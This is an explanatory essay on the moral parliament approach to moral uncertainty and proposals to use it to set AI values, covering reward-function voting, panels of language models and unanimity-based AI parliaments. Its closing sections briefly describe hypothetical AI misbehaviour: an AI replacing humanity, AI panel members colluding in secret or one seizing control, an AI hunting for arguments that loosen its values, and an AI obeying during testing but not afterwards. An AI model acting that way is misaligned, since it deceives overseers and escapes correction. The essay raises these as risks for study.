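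The egoists and utilitarians could agree to give the egoists full control if the universe is small and 10% control if it is vast. This raises the egoists' expected share of control from 50% to 55% and the utilitarians' expected value by about 80%. Suppose you then learn that the universe is small. If you honour the deal, you live as a complete egoist, although you are as confident in utilitarianism as before. If the parliament had instead first met after the discovery, the utilitarians would have half the votes.

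No such meeting took place, so it isn't obvious that you are bound by what the delegates would have agreed. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai repeated the suggestion that it might be rational to act as if the delegates had made the deal, but granted that total utilitarians might not accept this. Decisionism seems to favour bargaining after the discovery, since you can't now decide what to do in a universe you know you don't live in.

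### Voting in circles

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major theoretical defect of the parliament. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories, which rank three options like this:

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the delegates vote for A over B, two-thirds for B over C, and two-thirds for C over A. So if you had C, you would pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C, ending up with C again and less money. My Favourite Option has the same defect. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids it, as long as its scale stays fixed, because it gives every option a single number.

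Newberry and Ord reply that avoiding fanaticism almost always has a drawback of this sort. They rely on an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts. Suppose you have a certain gain and can swap it for a very slightly smaller chance of an enormously larger gain, then make the same kind of swap again and again. If every swap is an improvement and the improvements add up, you should prefer a minute chance of an astronomical gain to the certain gain you started with, which is fanatical. To avoid this, you must either refuse one of the swaps, however much larger the gain, which Beckstead calls timid, or accept that a series of improvements can leave you worse off, which is intransitive.

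This shows that every method lacks some desirable property, but that doesn't fully justify the parliament's cycle. The cycle in the table involves no tiny credences or enormous stakes, so a method could resist fanaticism without it. A timid method might avoid both fanaticism and cycles, and Newberry and Ord suggest exploring one.

### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

The Nash formula can give the same score to splitting a budget and to holding a weighted lottery for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they wouldn't be, the formula recommends splitting for the wrong reason.

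The Nash formula averages each theory's gains before multiplying across theories, so it discourages gambling on which theory is true but not gambling on ordinary luck. In an example equivalent to one from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, you have 50% credence in each of two theories, and the default is worth zero. One act is worth 2 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second. Another act has the same scores if a coin lands heads, but the scores swap if it lands tails. Either act gives you a 50% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 1, so MEC rates them equally. But the Nash formula gives 1.41 for the first act and 1.5 for the second. It is hard to see why adding the coin should make the act any better.

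One possible defence is that if thousands of donors each held the lottery, the charities would receive about the same amounts as if every donor had split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject this because it concerns how to coordinate many people, when the problem was what one uncertain person should do. They think MEC handles the case better. MEC recommends splitting if each charity does less good per dollar as it gets more money. Otherwise, they suggest, splitting may be no better than giving everything to one charity.

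The marketplace approach has a better answer for budgets. Its default is the proportional split, and representatives have no reason to abandon it for a lottery that each of them values exactly as much. For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions of their theory, in which you either hold the lottery or take the option most likely to win it. They leave this open, since one of them finds it plausible to randomize over whether to push a man in front of a trolley and another finds the idea wildly unattractive.

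### Threats and the rules of the house

Bostrom wanted to forbid the delegates from blackmailing one another. Without such a rule, ten of a hundred delegates could threaten to vote for an option that is slightly bad according to their own theory but worth −10,000 according to the theory of the other ninety. The ninety believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so for them the threat carries an expected loss of 1,000, and they would accept almost any smaller loss to prevent it. The ten would gain influence out of proportion to your credence in their theory, and the delegates with the most to lose would be the easiest to exploit.

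You can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't make threats, but you have to say what counts as one. A natural test is whether a delegate would do the same thing with nobody to bargain with. By this test, the anti-natalist representative who plans to fund contraception isn't threatening the total utilitarian, because anti-natalism recommends it anyway. The Moral Marketplace Theory builds in something like this test, since its default has each representative spend money as their theory recommends. The Nash formula also prevents threats during the bargaining, because you fix the default beforehand. The choice of default can still favour one side, though.

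The rules on threats are only one part of the moral parliament's procedure, which nobody has fully specified. Political theorists don't agree on the best real parliament, and every voting system has at least one important theoretical flaw. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, though they don't think this refutes the idea.

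Newberry and Ord also point out that you can describe the rival methods as parliaments. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. In My Favourite Option, delegates vote by approving every option that their theory permits. In MEC, delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins. Neither of these last two allows deals. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this could suggest the parliament adds little of substance. But describing the methods this way makes the dispute with MEC easier to state, as a disagreement about whether the delegates should bargain or just report their scores.

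### What the authors conclude

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of MEC, mainly because of Jenny's case and the coin flips. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it resists fanaticism. But in the 2024 journal version of the paper, they call it an open question whether bargaining or equal-spread MEC is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer bargaining, provided each theory starts with its own share of the resources.

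Newberry and Ord call the parliament promising. They think that My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option face fatal objections, but that MEC's defenders may yet overcome theirs. They also think that even if MEC is the correct standard, people might come closer to meeting it by imagining a parliament than by trying to calculate expected choiceworthiness. That is plausible for someone who has no idea how to compare two theories' units, but nobody has tested it. As Kira's dinner shows, it can be hard to predict what even a small parliament would decide.

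## Could a moral parliament set the values of an AI system?

The people who build AI systems disagree about ethics, and any of them may be wrong. A powerful AI system built to follow a false moral theory could do more damage than a person who acts on one, because the system could apply the theory everywhere and might be hard to correct, while a person may later change their mind.

Hendrycks (2023) writes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that a utilitarian AI might decide humans are an inefficient use of resources and replace them with digital beings, while a Kantian AI might obey its rules rigidly and do nothing to improve anyone's life. Even a theory that everyone accepts today could be mistaken, as many common views about race and sex in the 1960s were, and an AI that adopted it could make the mistake permanent.

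Hendrycks suggests that the AI should simulate a moral parliament and follow its decisions. If people think utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being correct, and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30% each, the theories' delegates get seats in those proportions. He imagines a deal in which the utilitarians agree not to replace humanity and the Kantians agree to maximize human wellbeing.

This deal is a guess, like the verdict on Kira's dinner. If the utilitarian delegates expected a lottery to decide the outcome, they would compare the deal with a 40% chance of replacing humanity, and they might prefer that chance if they thought digital beings would have vastly better lives. They would then lose the vote if the other 60% united against them. Humanity would survive, but nobody would have agreed to improve its wellbeing. Hendrycks says that a moral parliament would not guarantee a beneficial AI,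 but would probably make catastrophe less likely when combined with other measures.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give another reason for doubt. Suppose you learn that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection did something similar to our values, by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Some of these arguments apply to all of morality, and others only to particular values, such as favouring our own species.

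These arguments are very controversial, but Dale and Saad point out that they can matter even if unsound. They may affect how confident you should be in different theories. An AI might also come across one and abandon the values its designers gave it.

People have used the parliament for three purposes in AI. One is to combine several reward functions when training a system. Another is to organize a panel of language models that argue for different theories. The third, in Hendrycks's work, is to describe what a powerful AI should try to bring about.

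### Combining reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) gave a system a separate reward function for each moral theory and looked for ways to choose actions when the rewards have no common scale. They tested two methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

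In the first method, Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions as events unfold. The system multiplies the votes by the credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns to spend its votes in whatever way serves it best. (The name refers to Nash's work on competitive games, not to his bargaining formula, and the theories cannot make binding deals.)

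The second method, variance voting, rules out tactical voting. It extends equal-spread MEC to sequences of actions, using variance as the measure of spread.

One of the grid worlds offers a compromise. Here are the scores with ten people on the main track:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Switch tracks and hit two people | −2 | −1 |
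| Do nothing and hit ten people | −10 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the system chose the option ranked highest by the theory with more credence, and it practically never switched tracks. Variance voting does select the compromise, which is to switch. With equal credences, switching scores about 0.49 after rescaling, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27.

In Nash voting, the majority theory can count on winning, so it has no reason to compromise. Bostrom and Ord's imaginary lottery was meant to solve this problem. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without telling them which opponent they faced, the system did sometimes switch tracks, which gives some support to the idea behind the lottery.

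Nash voting also ignored the stakes in a single trolley problem, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. But when the same budget of votes had to cover two problems in a row, and the stakes in the second were unknown in advance, the theories saved votes if the stakes in the first were low. As with Jenny's two choices, having more than one decision helped.

Variance voting has the same weakness as Abdullah's grant-making. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory would ever recommend pressing it, but adding it often changed the system's choice under variance voting from switching tracks to doing nothing. It did not affect Nash voting. Suppose the choice is between hitting ten people and switching to hit one, and variance voting rescales the scores for this choice alone. Without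 the button, the system switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the button, that threshold rises to 77%.

In these experiments, the researchers assigned the scores themselves. A robot in a real hospital would need reward functions that detect injuries, lies and broken promises, and Ecoffet and Lehman call creating them a substantial challenge.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, ask whether the credences should change with the situation. They return to the firefighting robot, which can now save either a patient or a stock of scarce insulin in a burning hospital. They treat a credence as the share of people who support a theory, here 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology. The robot cannot reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they multiply the utilitarian share by 0.1 when the robot evaluates saving the insulin. The shares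 become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 13% and 87% when rescaled to add up to 100%. When the robot evaluates saving the patient, the shares stay at 60% and 40%.

Adjusting credences separately for each action can override a unanimous preference. In another version of the case, the robot weighs two forms of utilitarianism that both favour saving the insulin, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. Its credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% when it evaluates saving the insulin, but 13% and 87% when it evaluates saving the patient. Saving the insulin scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and saving the patient scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot saves the patient.

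Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when you combine the groups. But every delegate in a parliament would have voted for the insulin. An unreliable forecast also creates uncertainty about facts, not about morality. It could lower the utilitarian score for saving the insulin without making utilitarianism any less likely to be true.

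### Panels of language models

In 2023, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed an Automated Moral Parliament in which each delegate consists of three language models. The first writes an answer to a moral question. The second rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit the delegate's theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. The third scores the finished answers from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins, so the final choice is closer to MEC than to a vote, although the rewriting allows some compromise.

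Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed 40 answers to moral questions to Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, along with scores that people had chosen for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then gave each of 20 new answers three scores, one for each theory. For comparison, the same models gave each answer a single score without seeing any examples, which counted for all three theories. The table shows the total squared error.

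| Model | One score, no examples | Three scores, 40 examples | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The average reduction is 57.3%, but the comparison was unfair. A single score cannot match three different targets, such as the 0.9, 0 and 0.7 for an answer that rejected taking organs from prisoners. The examples also showed how generously people had scored answers under each theory. Someone who ignored the new questions and gave every answer the average scores from the 40 examples would have had a total error of about 3.9, an average reduction of 49%. The test therefore provides very little evidence about moral judgement, and none about bargaining.

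A working panel would also need delegates that stay loyal to their theories. A delegate can trade votes or accept a compromise, but if the others persuade it to abandon its theory, that theory is no longer represented. Several experiments with groups of models suggest that this could be a problem.

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) staged two debates about how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. In each, OpenAI's o3 model played six characters, who made their cases, replied to one another and voted in secret on four fixed policies. Four characters, including a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist, took part in both debates. In the second, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. Both panels chose the same policy, but replacing the two characters changed the final positions of the four who stayed.

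Some of this may be legitimate. If a lawyer points out that a policy is likely to end up in court, a consequentialist has a new consequence to consider. But Zohny ran only one debate with each panel, and the model can answer differently each time, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

Discussion can also push a whole group in one direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three identical copies. In dilemmas about harming someone directly to help more people, discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. It had no significant effect when the harm was indirect. If delegates for deontology shifted the same way, utilitarianism would have more influence than its credence justifies. But the models were not assigned theories, and Keshmirian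 and colleagues note that giving them different starting positions might strengthen or weaken the effect.

The order of speaking also affects how readily models agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models answered simultaneously and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist. Its debates with Claude ended in immediate agreement nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but only 40% if GPT-4.1 did.

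A theory could therefore gain or lose influence in a parliament because of which model represents it or when that model speaks. These models also had no theories to defend, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

Training a model to argue for moral theories may not make it a firmer delegate. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training on 156 dilemmas, each argued from five ethical perspectives. According to its full title, rewarding a model for its own moral arguments makes it "decisive but pliable". The dilemmas also offer little practice in compromise, because the researchers kept only those in which no action could fulfil both conflicting duties.

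### A parliament that can refuse to act

Dale and Saad want a panel of AIs less to give each theory its fair share of influence than to stop a powerful AI from doing something terrible after a bad argument changes its values. They think the system should be able to respond to debunking arguments, but should err on the side of changing its values too little rather than too much. People should be able to correct its mistakes, and it should not cost so much more than unsafe systems that nobody uses it.

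Dale and Saad's parliament consists of AIs with different outlooks, which could come from different designs, training or prompts. The members might run in a virtual environment and affect the outside world only through their votes. The parliament acts only if all or a large share of them agree. Dale and Saad hope that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead others, so that most mistakes will be failures to act, which people can correct by replacing members.

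Dale and Saad suggest a test with three copies of GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them fabricated evidence that our belief in the badness of premature death evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If killing the person requires a unanimous vote, the parliament passes the test as long as at least one member votes against it. Dale and Saad do not report running the test.

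The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If a bad argument has a 10% chance of fooling each of three members independently, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three. If they are copies of one model with the same weaknesses, the chance could be close to 10%. Debate might make the parliament's reasoning easier for people to follow, but it could also lead to groupthink or secret cooperation, or let one member take control. Dale and Saad suggest having members vote independently, splitting them into two chambers, limiting their terms or erasing their memories. People could also keep a veto.

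Unlike Bostrom's moral parliament, Dale and Saad's proposal does not give members votes in proportion to credence. Under a unanimity rule, a theory with 1% credence could block everything. That may be acceptable if doing nothing is safe, but Dale and Saad admit that it often isn't, for example when an AI is driving on a motorway.

### Who sets the credences, and would the AI obey?

Somebody has to allocate the seats in a parliament that guides a powerful AI. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's credences or a survey of the people affected. But a survey, like the one Rethink Priorities used for its model parliament, may measure disagreement between people rather than any individual's moral uncertainty.

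*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, proposes bargaining between people instead of moral theories. An AI would approximate the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach. One way to define the ideal agreement is to apply the Nash formula to people's gains, without credences. Simulating a negotiation takes time and computing power, so the AI would often follow a simple rule instead. It would choose the method with the highest expected product of gains, after a deduction for the time and computing power the method uses.

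This subtraction makes the AI's choice depend on the scale of each person's scores, a problem the Nash formula had avoided. Rescaling one person's scores changes the product of gains but not the amount subtracted for computing, so it could lead the AI to run a full simulation where it would otherwise have followed a rule.

Whoever allocates the seats has a great deal of power. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime could build its own values into an AI, and a parliament would not prevent this if the regime chose the delegates. Fixing the credences permanently would also preserve today's mistakes, though less completely than fixing a single theory would. Ecoffet and Lehman show that a system can be trained in advance for many different credences, so its designers can change them later without retraining it. Letting the AI revise its own credences is riskier. Dale and Saad worry that an AI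 that responds to debunking arguments might seek out the ones that would make its values easier to satisfy.

Even if everyone agreed on the delegates, the credences and the voting rules, getting the AI to follow the parliament's decisions would be a separate technical problem. Hendrycks compares a deceptive AI to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. An AI could likewise follow the parliament's decisions during testing and ignore them afterwards.
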